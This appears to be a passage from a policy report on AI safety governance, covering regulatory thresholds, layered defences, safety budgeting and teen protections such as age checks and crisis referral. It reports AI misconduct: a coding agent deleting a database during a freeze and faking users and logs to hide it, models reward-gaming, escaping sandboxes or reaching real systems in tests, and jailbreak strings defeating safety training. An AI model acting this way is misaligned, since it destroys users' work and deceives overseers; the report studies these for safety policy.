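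By November 2026 the MPs' committee had recommended much of what he wanted, including a regulator separate from AISI. The government had not gone as far. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for international agreement, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. At home, the prime minister asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help.

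### Why a line drawn by computing power goes wrong

People who want to regulate models and their developers have to decide whom the rules should cover. Most proposals have set a threshold based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this was practical because, for several years, progress came mainly from scaling up pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Large runs needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators could track, and the amount of compute roughly predicted how capable the model would be. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26.

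Ball and Ramakrishnan think this proxy has stopped working well. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed the bill with the 10^26 threshold, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1 crossed the threshold, but o1-mini almost certainly did not.

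Models of this kind also perform better when they have longer to think. More inference compute, the computing power used while a model answers, can therefore raise a model's abilities without adding to its training compute. A threshold on training compute does not account for this, or for dozens of small models working in parallel, each below the threshold.

The total also depends on which computation counts. Later training stages once took about 1% of the total, but by 2025 industry observers put them at 10 to 20%. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations in its main training run, another 1 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data, and 1 × 10^25 on a failed stretch that it had to repeat. If everything counts, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the law applies. Excluding either of the smaller items lowers the total to 9.5 × 10^25, and the law doesn't apply. Two states could reach different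 answers about the same model, and a company near the threshold has good reason to prefer the lower count.

The threshold also becomes too broad over time, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary models eventually cross a line that lawmakers meant for exceptional ones. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, cites the research group Epoch AI in reporting that at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold by June 2025 and that forecasters expect 357 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation calls the cost to developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk "a compliance tax". A fixed threshold can therefore burden the developers of harmless large models while missing small models that are dangerous.

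Sexton and the Center for Data Innovation would respond by defining the frontier more by what models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan foresee two problems with that. Researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and identifying and measuring them is hardest during training, when some dangerous traits are likely to appear. The more serious problem is that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Governments rely heavily on companies' own research to learn about these risks, so discouraging it would leave them knowing less.

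### Regulating the company instead

Their alternative is to apply the law to companies based on their spending. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could change the figure or count only spending on computing power. Either way, the company's total counts, whichever models the money went into. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and expect that list to change much more slowly than the list of leading models.

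They leave open what the rules would require, which could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Under one option, the company would report at fixed intervals whether it had found dangerous abilities in any system it was training, storing or running, and what precautions it had taken. Officials would then no longer need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

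The bigger gain is that the rules can cover dangers that do not come from any model's properties. A foreign government might steal a training method, or a hostile employee might sabotage safety systems. The company might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on its other software and staff. The theft of a training method lies outside both P and M, since neither a better filter nor training the model to behave better would stop it, though good locks and careful hiring might.

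One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. They also argue that a high threshold spares start-ups the burden of regulation, whereas rules on use can catch almost any business. They cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

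Critics also object that such rules would address risks nobody has yet observed. Supporters concede that researchers dispute whether experiments in which models deceive their developers predict behaviour in the real world. They answer that early regulation should mainly gather evidence, which is a good argument for compulsory disclosure but a much weaker one for licences. The incidents of 2026 have since weakened the objection to rules on AI hacking, but it is stronger against rules on biological weapons.

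The most serious gap is at the lower end. The rules would not cover a laboratory that trained a dangerous open-weight model for $200 million, or Wren, however it fine-tuned a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier, beyond heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure, which Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes four kinds of threshold, based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's performance and its impact. The options look like this once Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test joins them:

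| What brings a company under the rules | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A model that took more than 10^26 operations | Misses small capable models and, as computing gets cheaper, catches ordinary ones |
| A dangerous ability | A high score at finding software flaws | Gives developers a reason not to look |
| Company spending | More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Misses dangerous work done cheaply |
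| Reach | A large number of commercial users | Applies only after release |

Reach is the only one of these that could cover a popular companion app built on someone else's model, but it would not address a model that escapes during testing.

Lawmakers can combine triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a possible intermediate step, a law covering all the risky activities of any developer with at least one model above 10^26 operations. This would deal with much of the o1-mini problem, because a company that makes a small capable model has often made a large one too. Disputes over how to count operations would remain.

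Recent American proposals mix the two approaches. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a developer released an advanced model, which makes the model the unit of regulation. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and public use. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

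Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further towards regulating the company. Under her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve a charter, renewable every ten years. The conditions include union representation on the board and a ban on taking part in search or social media, neither of which has much to do with whether a model is safe. Once lawmakers regulate the company itself, they can attach almost any condition. Smaller firms would need a charter from a new federal authority, but the framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether Wren would need one.

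## The case for both, and how to set the proportions

Few people on either side want to abandon the other side's work. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep refusals of child sexual abuse material in the model, and Ritchie would keep Britain's sector regulators. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, took the middle position in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, his May 2024 reply to the Princeton essay. He argued that finding the right place for each measure takes skill.

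Other writers reach the same position by pointing out a gap in one kind of measure. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, call filters "necessary, but wholly insufficient". A filter has to run on every message, so companies favour cheap, fast ones that look for threats or banned words. A chatbot can give plausible but wrong financial advice, or treat one ethnic group worse than another, without triggering these filters. But they discuss only filters, and they recommend more testing and monitoring, some of which happens in the product. Their argument therefore doesn't show that age checks, time limits and filters together would fall short. Their criticism also applies better to a list of banned words than to newer filters such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which reason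 from a written policy.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that training is a single layer of protection, with no other safeguard if a jailbreak, careless fine-tuning or an unfamiliar situation defeats it. They would build safety into the software around an AI agent, using controls such as permission checks and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what the agent can reach. They collected 52 incidents and recorded which of these controls could have prevented or softened each one. In one case, a coding agent deleted a database while changes were frozen, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide what it had done. A permission check would have blocked the deletion. Better training might also have kept the agent from trying it or covering it up, but Ng and colleagues coded only for the controls. Their survey is good evidence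 that controls around the model are needed, but it doesn't show that work on the model is unnecessary.

The think tank Centre for Future Generations finds both kinds of measure inadequate. According to its *AI governance challenges part 2*, testing and fine-tuning can reduce plainly dangerous abilities, such as deceiving users, but not the ability to read and write, whose danger depends on how people use it. Filters and standing instructions address that use, but a motivated user can get around them by writing in plain English.

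### Layers that fail together

Combining such measures is usually called defence in depth. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models are able to do, distinguishes three layers: control of the training data, changes to the model's parameters or internal workings, and checks on inputs, outputs and actions once people are using it. Each layer has its own typical failures when used alone, so the paper recommends using all three. The first two count as model-level work in this report, but that is no reason to spend two thirds of the money on them.

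Aircraft and chemical-plant designers have used layers of protection for decades, and they worry that a single fault could defeat every layer, a risk AI companies mention less often. McDermid and colleagues explain that safety engineers try to remove every single point of failure, meaning any one fault that can cause harm by itself. They do this through redundancy (having a spare) and diversity (making the spare work differently from the original). Without diversity, the original and the spare can fail together because they run the same software or because one flood knocks out both.

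Layers of protection in AI systems can share weaknesses in many ways. McDermid and colleagues point out that two supposedly different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and that a safeguard adapted from the main model may share its weaknesses. Suppose Wren screens replies with a filter that it made by fine-tuning the model that writes them. If the girl writes that everyone would feel lighter without her, and the model takes this for a remark about dieting, the filter may well make the same mistake. Wren would then have two layers but little more protection than one would give. Ng and colleagues cite older research in which adding the same strings of characters to a harmful request broke the safety training of five models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Yet they describe their recommended layers as operating independently. Where several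 of those layers are language models, a company should test that independence before relying on it.

Some arrangements that look like two layers also work as only one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, then a slower reasoning model to review what they picked. This saves computing power and reduces false alarms, but it gives no second chance to catch a dangerous message that the classifiers miss, because the reasoning model never sees it. If the classifiers catch 95% of dangerous messages and the reasoning model correctly judges 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%, fewer than either would alone.

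Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the usual filters to measure what the models could do, and an error in an outside firm's test setup had given the models internet access. Anthropic concedes that it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the test setup.

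The model's own restraint might have served as another layer. But the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. The configuration error therefore removed the barrier and may also have weakened the model's reasons for stopping. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the setup fails and the model does have access, when the old wording would be false.

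### A budget in invented figures

The main objection to doing both is that the advice leaves the proportions open. A company could add one junior employee to whichever side it neglects and truthfully claim to be doing both.

This example uses invented figures to show what a better answer would need. Suppose chatbots cause 100 units of expected harm a year, where expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability. Of these, 40 arise in conversations like the girl's, 35 come from people misusing a company-hosted service, and 25 arise outside any product, for instance when someone alters a downloaded model. Product-level measures stop 60% of the harm in conversations, 50% of the harm from misuse and none of the rest. Model-level work stops 50%, 40% and 40% respectively.

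| Harm left (invented figures) | In conversations | Misuse of a hosted service | Outside any product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
| Product-level measures alone | 16 | 17.5 | 25 | 58.5 |
| Model-level work alone | 20 | 21 | 15 | 56 |
| Both, if their failures are independent | 8 | 10.5 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Both, if they stop the same cases | 16 | 17.5 | 15 | 48.5 |
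| Perfect product-level measures alone | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Product-level measures reduce harm more in the two columns where they work at all, but model-level work leaves slightly less harm overall because it also works in the last column. That small advantage depends on how much harm occurs outside products. If the figures were 60, 35 and 5 instead, product-level measures alone would leave 46.5 units of harm and model-level work alone would leave 54.

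How much the two approaches overlap matters more than which one is better. If they fail independently, adding product-level measures to model-level work removes 22.5 more units and leaves 33.5. If both stop the same cases, it removes only 7.5 more and leaves 48.5. The difference is 15 units, whereas choosing the better single approach saves only 2.5. The result could also be better than under independence, with only 18.5 units remaining if each approach caught as many as possible of the cases the other missed. A company deciding on its next filter should therefore test it on the conversations its model handles badly, and give less weight to the filter's score on harmful messages in general.

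In the example, even perfect product-level measures leave 25 units of harm, so they are not sufficient on their own. The 25 is an assumption, so the example can't prove that this holds in practice. Settling the question would require estimates of how much harm arises where no product-level measure can act, and of how much of that harm model-level work can prevent. In the example, model-level work prevents ten of the 25 units, so 15 would remain even if a company combined it with perfect product-level measures.

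### Where the next dollar should go

If a company with a fixed safety budget could reduce harm by moving a dollar from the model to the product, it should keep moving money until the last dollar spent on each side reduces harm by the same amount. Economists would call this equalising marginal returns. A company with new money to spend should first buy whatever removes the most harm per dollar, then recalculate, because that purchase changes the value of the remaining options.

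Because product-level and model-level work overlap, the sums have to be repeated as either improves. When failures are independent, the harm left in a category is h(1 − p)(1 − m), where h is the original harm, p the share that product-level measures stop and m the share that model-level work stops. Raising p by ten percentage points removes 0.1 × h(1 − m) units of harm, so better product-level measures add less when the model is already better, and vice versa.

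Take a company that already has both in place, with 33.5 units left. It has two offers, again with invented prices:

- For $2 million it can raise both of its product-level success rates by ten points, to 70% and 60%. That removes 4.1 units, or about 2.1 per million dollars.
- For $4 million it can raise all three of its model-level rates by ten points. That removes 5.85 units, or about 1.5 per million.

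The company buys the product-level improvement. The next ten points on the product side cost $4 million, because the easy fixes are gone, and would again remove 4.1 units, or about 1.0 per million dollars. The model-level improvement would now remove only 5.1 units, because the product improvement already prevents some of the same harm. That is still about 1.3 per million, so the company buys it. By the end, it has spent a third of its new money on the product and two thirds on the model, although the product was the better buy at the start. The rule determines the order of purchases, and any percentage split results from those purchases and will change with prices.

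The proportions also depend on whose harm a company counts. If this company ignored harm outside any product, the model-level improvement would remove 2.6 units in the second round instead of 5.1, and the company would buy more product-level measures. Customers don't suffer that outside harm while using the company's service, and courts often won't trace it to the company, so a firm that cares mainly about its own users and lawsuits will tend to undervalue model-level work. Wren can hardly buy model-level work if it rents its model. Each firm's spending also affects what the others do, which complicates the rule further once a regulator steps in.

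### Why rare catastrophes strain the rule

The rule requires a probability for every harm. Companies can estimate the probability of bad replies to distressed teenagers by reading a sample of conversations, but nobody can estimate the probability of an engineered pandemic that way.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He takes seriously the objection that few disturbed people would have the patience for months of laboratory work, and he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he argues that motives change, some terrorists are patient, and a wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once".

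Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *AI safety is not a model property* that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Amodei thinks a model could help with these practical difficulties by talking someone through them step by step, as technical support does. All three favour screening DNA orders, but American federal law does not require it, and Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. There may be an excellent case for building such defences, but until they exist they are a poor reason to leave a model unguarded.

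A hypothetical case shows how much the answer depends on the missing probability. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and a filter costing $50 million a year would halve the chance of it happening. If the chance without the filter is 1 in 10,000 a year, the filter saves 50 expected lives a year at $1 million each, which many governments would pay. If the chance is 1 in a million, the filter saves half an expected life a year, at $100 million per life. There is no record of past AI-assisted pandemics to help choose between these figures, so two reasonable companies could apply the same rule and reach opposite answers.

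Expected harm also treats a certain loss of 100 lives as equal to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a million. Many people would pay more to avoid the second, since a society can recover from the first far more easily. But if catastrophes get extra weight, anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could claim the whole budget. A workable compromise is to set aside a minimum amount for the few catastrophes that could plausibly happen, and to allocate the rest according to expected harm. Choosing the minimum would still require judgement. Amodei wants governments to begin by requiring transparency and to legislate for specific risks as the evidence gets stronger, and he thinks such a law may soon be justified for biological weapons.

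Layered defenses must be much stronger when the tolerable failure rate is tiny. McDermid and colleagues contrast the targets common in their field, which can be as low as one unsafe failure in a million operations or even lower, with published tests in which tens of percent of jailbreaks succeeded. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because a successful jailbreak isn't a disaster by itself. Still, if each layer let through one attempt in ten, a company would need six fully independent layers to reach one in a million, or twelve if each let through three in ten. Nobody has twelve independent layers, so weaknesses shared between layers are especially damaging here.

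McDermid and colleagues also propose a way for companies to learn about disasters before they happen. When a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, sets a target for incidents, they would include every time a safeguard has to act, since several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm. A company that logged every dangerous answer its filters caught after the model failed to refuse would have hundreds of data points instead of none. Those data would not reveal a fault that defeats every layer at once, because such a fault produces no near misses.

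### What companies disclose about their own split

None of the large AI companies publishes a full account of how it divides safety money or staff between its models and its products. The best recent source on Anthropic's spending is its S-1, the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, but it does not show this split. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not reveal how it decides between these. Safety work could fall into more than one category, with filters counted under serving customers and alignment research under research.

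Amodei writes in his essay that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of inference costs (the cost of running the model for users) on some models. He calls them a second line of defence behind the model's own training. If 5% applied to everything Anthropic spent on serving customers in those six months, the classifiers would have cost about $119 million, or 1.3% of its total computing bill. That estimate is probably too high, since the 5% figure covers only some models. It also leaves out the cost of all other filters.

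The classifiers may cost much more in lost sales. According to the filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, customer demand exceeds Anthropic's available computing power, so computing power used for classifiers can't be used to serve customers. Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in that half-year. If it could have sold the classifiers' share of computing at the same rate, that $119 million of computing would have brought in roughly $800 million. This makes Amodei's worry about a prisoner's dilemma more concrete, because no law requires companies to keep such classifiers, and a rival that removed them could undercut the rest.

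OpenAI's figure is larger. In October 2025 it said that safety reasoning had reached 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That covers text as well as images and videos, which a reasoning model checks step by step as another model generates them, so the two companies' percentages do not measure the same thing. Both figures are for filters, probably because the compute used by a classifier that runs on every reply is easier to measure than the compute spent on making a model more honest, which overlaps with the training that makes it more useful.

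Safety work also takes time, which would not appear in a budget. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of a training run after the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. It found problems in more than 10% of them. To test the effects of such flaws, it then deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, though the released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

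It is hard to tell from the prospectus how much weight to give these sacrifices. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading, concludes that the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written for investors, so this framing may reveal little about what Anthropic does.

Pledges to devote a set share of resources to safety also have a poor record. In a 2024 headline listed under gwern.net's *'AI safety' tag*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never supplied the fifth of its computing power it had pledged for safety work on the most dangerous AI.

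Paper counts from Ng and colleagues are a rough substitute for data on research spending. They classified the titles of all 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2023 to 2025, and estimate that 8 to 12 times as many were about safety during training as about safety in deployment. This ratio reflects academic taste more than company budgets, because training methods make good conference papers, while a company that improves its account monitoring has good reason to keep the details from attackers.

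Anthropic also gave the most detailed account of staffing, saying in its August 2026 post that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, and most teams had finished by early summer. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic did not say how many researchers moved or how many engineers stayed where they were, so outsiders cannot calculate a proportion.

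Much of the work also falls outside the choice between product and model. Some of it, such as cutting the number of accounts with access to model weights and blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters, protects the company's own systems. Anthropic already sorts its safety goals into security, safeguards, alignment and policy. If it published staff numbers under those headings each year, outsiders could at least see how the balance was shifting.

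Anthropic admits that the push missed evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran for it. July's incidents happened in those evaluations. The company had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

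## What age checks, time limits and crisis protocols achieve

To decide whether to spend more on an age check, a company needs to know how much harm the check prevents, but companies rarely publish anything that would help. An interaction control works only if the system detects a signal, such as a birth date or a desperate message, and responds in a way that changes what the user, or someone close to the user, does next. If detection, response and behavior change each worked 70% of the time, the control would work about a third of the time. Most available figures cover only detection and response.

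| Control | Signal | Response | Harm it aims to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Stated age, identity document, face scan or patterns of use | Moves minors to a restricted version or shuts them out | A child using a service meant for adults |
| Time limits and break reminders | Minutes of use, time of day | Suggests a pause or locks the app | Lost sleep, dependence |
| Notices that the chatbot is not human | The start of a chat, or time elapsed | Displays a short statement | Mistaking the chatbot for a person, or relying on it as one |
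| Parental controls | A link between a parent's account and a child's | Applies the parent's settings and sends alerts | A family not knowing |
| Crisis detection and referral | Words or images that suggest danger | Shows a helpline, changes the reply or alerts someone | Suicide and self-harm |

### Misjudged ages

Asking for a birth date is the cheapest age check and the easiest to get around, as the girl on Wren found. Oregon's attorney general sued OpenAI for at least $2 billion in November 2026, alleging that for years the age checks on ChatGPT, the largest chatbot service, were little better. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), the state claims that until August 2026 children under 13 could open accounts without verifying their age, and teenagers could do so without confirming that a parent had agreed.

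OpenAI has said that its age prediction uses signals such as how long an account has existed and what times of day the user is usually active. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), since 18 August 2026 the company has automatically placed users in a version with stronger protections if the system estimates they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17.

Every age prediction system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Consider a hypothetical service with 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, whose system catches 90% of the minors and misjudges 5% of the adults. It would put 90 minors and 45 adults in the teen version and leave ten minors in the adult one. A third of the people in the teen version would then be adults, many of whom would be annoyed and some of whom would leave. A stricter setting might miss only five minors but misjudge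 150 adults. Any company using age prediction has to choose between missing more minors and misjudging more adults. Letting adults prove their age, as ChatGPT does, makes this tradeoff easier.

In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that estimates age from a photograph, and the best program was wrong by about three years on average on visa photographs. With an error of that size, the software can classify a 15-year-old as an adult.

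The minors whom a system misses are also unlikely to be a random sample, because a teenager who wants the adult version can lie about his age, avoid mentioning school and open a new account if the system catches him. More accurate age prediction usually requires more information about children, which creates a legal problem. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Analysing more of what children type would help the company identify them but could make the consent problem worse.

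Character.AI, the companion chatbot company that later settled a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it capped their chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap in stages. A ban removes the risk of a bad reply, which a teen version does not. But it works only when the company judges a user's age correctly, and the teenagers it turns away can download another companion app the same evening. Character.AI can tell from its own usage figures that a teenager left, but not whether he gave up chatbots or moved to another app.

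### Limits that users can dismiss

Software usually needs only a clock to detect when a user reaches a time limit, but responding effectively is harder. The software can suggest a break, which the user can ignore, or lock the app, which pushes the user elsewhere.

The best measurement of a limit that users can dismiss comes from social media. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could pass by entering a code. Average daily use fell only 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, which NPR reported in October 2024. In the documents, a project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal.

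Compulsory limits have not clearly done better. In November 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed some seven billion hours of play from before and after the rule and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*). Their data did not separate children from adults, so they could have missed a fall among children alone.

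Neither result applies neatly to companion chatbots. Unlike a game, a companion may ask why the user is leaving, which could make a reminder even easier to dismiss. But a teenager chatting because she can't sleep might welcome a reason to stop. A company could test the effect of reminders by giving them to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves' hours of use and sleep.

It is also uncertain how much harm shorter hours would prevent. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. The participants who chose to use it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the experiment randomised the kind of conversation and not the number of hours, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The case for a midnight cut-off is simpler, because teenagers who are chatting at 2 a.m. are missing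 sleep.

Default settings also affect how well time limits work. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by an American children's advocacy group, found that teenagers whose parents have not linked an account must set their own Study Hours and Quiet Hours, which limit when they can use the teen version. The limits then depend on teenagers who may not want to stop.

### Telling people what they already know

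Some laws now require companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to software. A reminder makes sense when someone might be mistaken, such as a customer who thinks a support agent is a person. It is less clear what it does for the girl on Wren, who downloaded an app that advertises an artificial friend.

Linnea Laestadius, a public-health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that reminders that a chatbot is not human could harm the people they are meant to protect. Users who become attached to companion chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine, so a reminder gives them no new information. It may make caring about something that cannot care back more painful, especially for someone with few other relationships. People also sometimes confide more in a machine because it is a machine, so a reminder could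 encourage disclosures that deepen the attachment.

This argument draws on related research on loneliness and disclosure. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not test reminders on companion users, and they call for studies of when and how to give them. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that reminders are harmless, and so not to make them more frequent just because that is easy. It is a much weaker reason to drop a single plain statement at sign-up, before users have formed an attachment.

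Users can also overlook a notice among the replies around it. The parents of Adam Raine, whose case comes below, allege that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. At that volume, someone who chatted for four hours a day on a service that displayed a notice every three hours would see one notice and hundreds of messages in the voice of a sympathetic friend. An operator worried about attachment would probably achieve more by changing that voice than by displaying notices.

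### Alerts that need a parent

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued the company. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*, parents can link their account to their teenager's and then change the teenager's settings. They can also receive an alert when the system flags the teenager as possibly in distress.

All this depends on teenagers' accounts being linked to a parent's. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families", while Common Sense Media argues from experience with social media that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Neither gives a number. Evan Spiegel, chief executive of the messaging app Snapchat, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million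 American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. ChatGPT's rate could be much higher, since parents may worry more about a chatbot, but only OpenAI could say.

Low uptake of linked accounts limits how much parental alerts can help. Suppose 10% of teenagers have linked accounts, the system detects half of all crises, and parents respond usefully to 80% of alerts. The alerts would then help in 4% of crises. Perfect detection would raise that to 8%, whereas getting half of families to link their accounts would raise it to 20%. The first families to sign up are probably the most attentive, so the teenagers who most need an alert may be the least likely to have a parent who receives one. For some teenagers the trouble is at home, and an alert to the parent could make it worse.

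Teenagers can also get around the controls. In written answers to senators, Raine (2025, *Questions for the Record*) cites a *Washington Post* columnist who bypassed ChatGPT's new controls within minutes. Blocking new accounts on a family's devices would make that harder, but teenagers could still use a friend's phone.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, who would receive a notification when the user might need support. The most isolated users, whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about, may have nobody to name.

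### Finding a crisis and passing it on

A service that detects a crisis can give a helpline number, reply more carefully, alert a parent, or refer the case to a human reviewer, who might contact the emergency services.

Researchers have mostly tested the first two responses by posing as users. RAND, an American research institute, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had ranked by risk. Fortune (2025) reported that all three mostly avoided answering the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones. That inconsistency is a problem because a person in danger doesn't always ask the most alarming question.

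Common Sense Media found a similar weakness in November 2025, when its staff tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on teenage accounts with the available protections switched on. According to *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but missed warning signs of anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis, among other conditions. Together these conditions affect about a fifth of young people. A system that looks for explicit statements will handle direct talk of suicide well but miss less direct warning signs.

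Oregon's complaint, as Freedom Bunker quotes it, gives the most specific figure, from a test of the newer teen version of ChatGPT. The test included more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In 25% of them, or more than 50, the chatbot offered no resource, not even general medical advice. The testers wrote the prompts, so the failure rate with real teenagers could be higher or lower.

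Some specialised apps are much safer than others, so the failures are avoidable. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps, covering 13 conditions. The testers, who worked with Stanford psychiatrists, rated one of the most popular apps an "unacceptable" risk and found a safer design in another.

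These studies all measure what the chatbot wrote. Because the testers were pretending to be in crisis, the studies could not show whether a real user would have called the helpline or whether calling would have helped. A company could learn this by varying how it presents the number and working with a helpline to count the calls that follow. Until someone does this, a 75% referral rate is evidence about the second of the three steps but not the third.

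Stronger crisis responses are difficult because only a small share of users show signs of crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. A detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 0.2% of other users would also raise about 1.8 million false alarms a week.

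Showing a helpline number by mistake takes a few seconds of the user's time, while sending police to a house by mistake could do real damage. Companies therefore have good reason to set a low bar for showing a number and a much higher one for involving other people, but no good reason to leave out the steps in between. A low-confidence flag could trigger a gentler reply, and several flags in a week could bring in a trained reviewer. The Raine family alleges that ChatGPT had the scores needed for intermediate steps like these but did not have the steps.

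### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a Californian high-school student, began using ChatGPT for homework in autumn 2024. Within months he was confiding in it about suicide, and he died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told the US Senate that the family had no idea he was suicidal. When they got into his phone about a week after his death, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media.

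His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They are suing for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). No court has decided whether the family's account is true, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image Adam sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". By March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often until after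 2 a.m.

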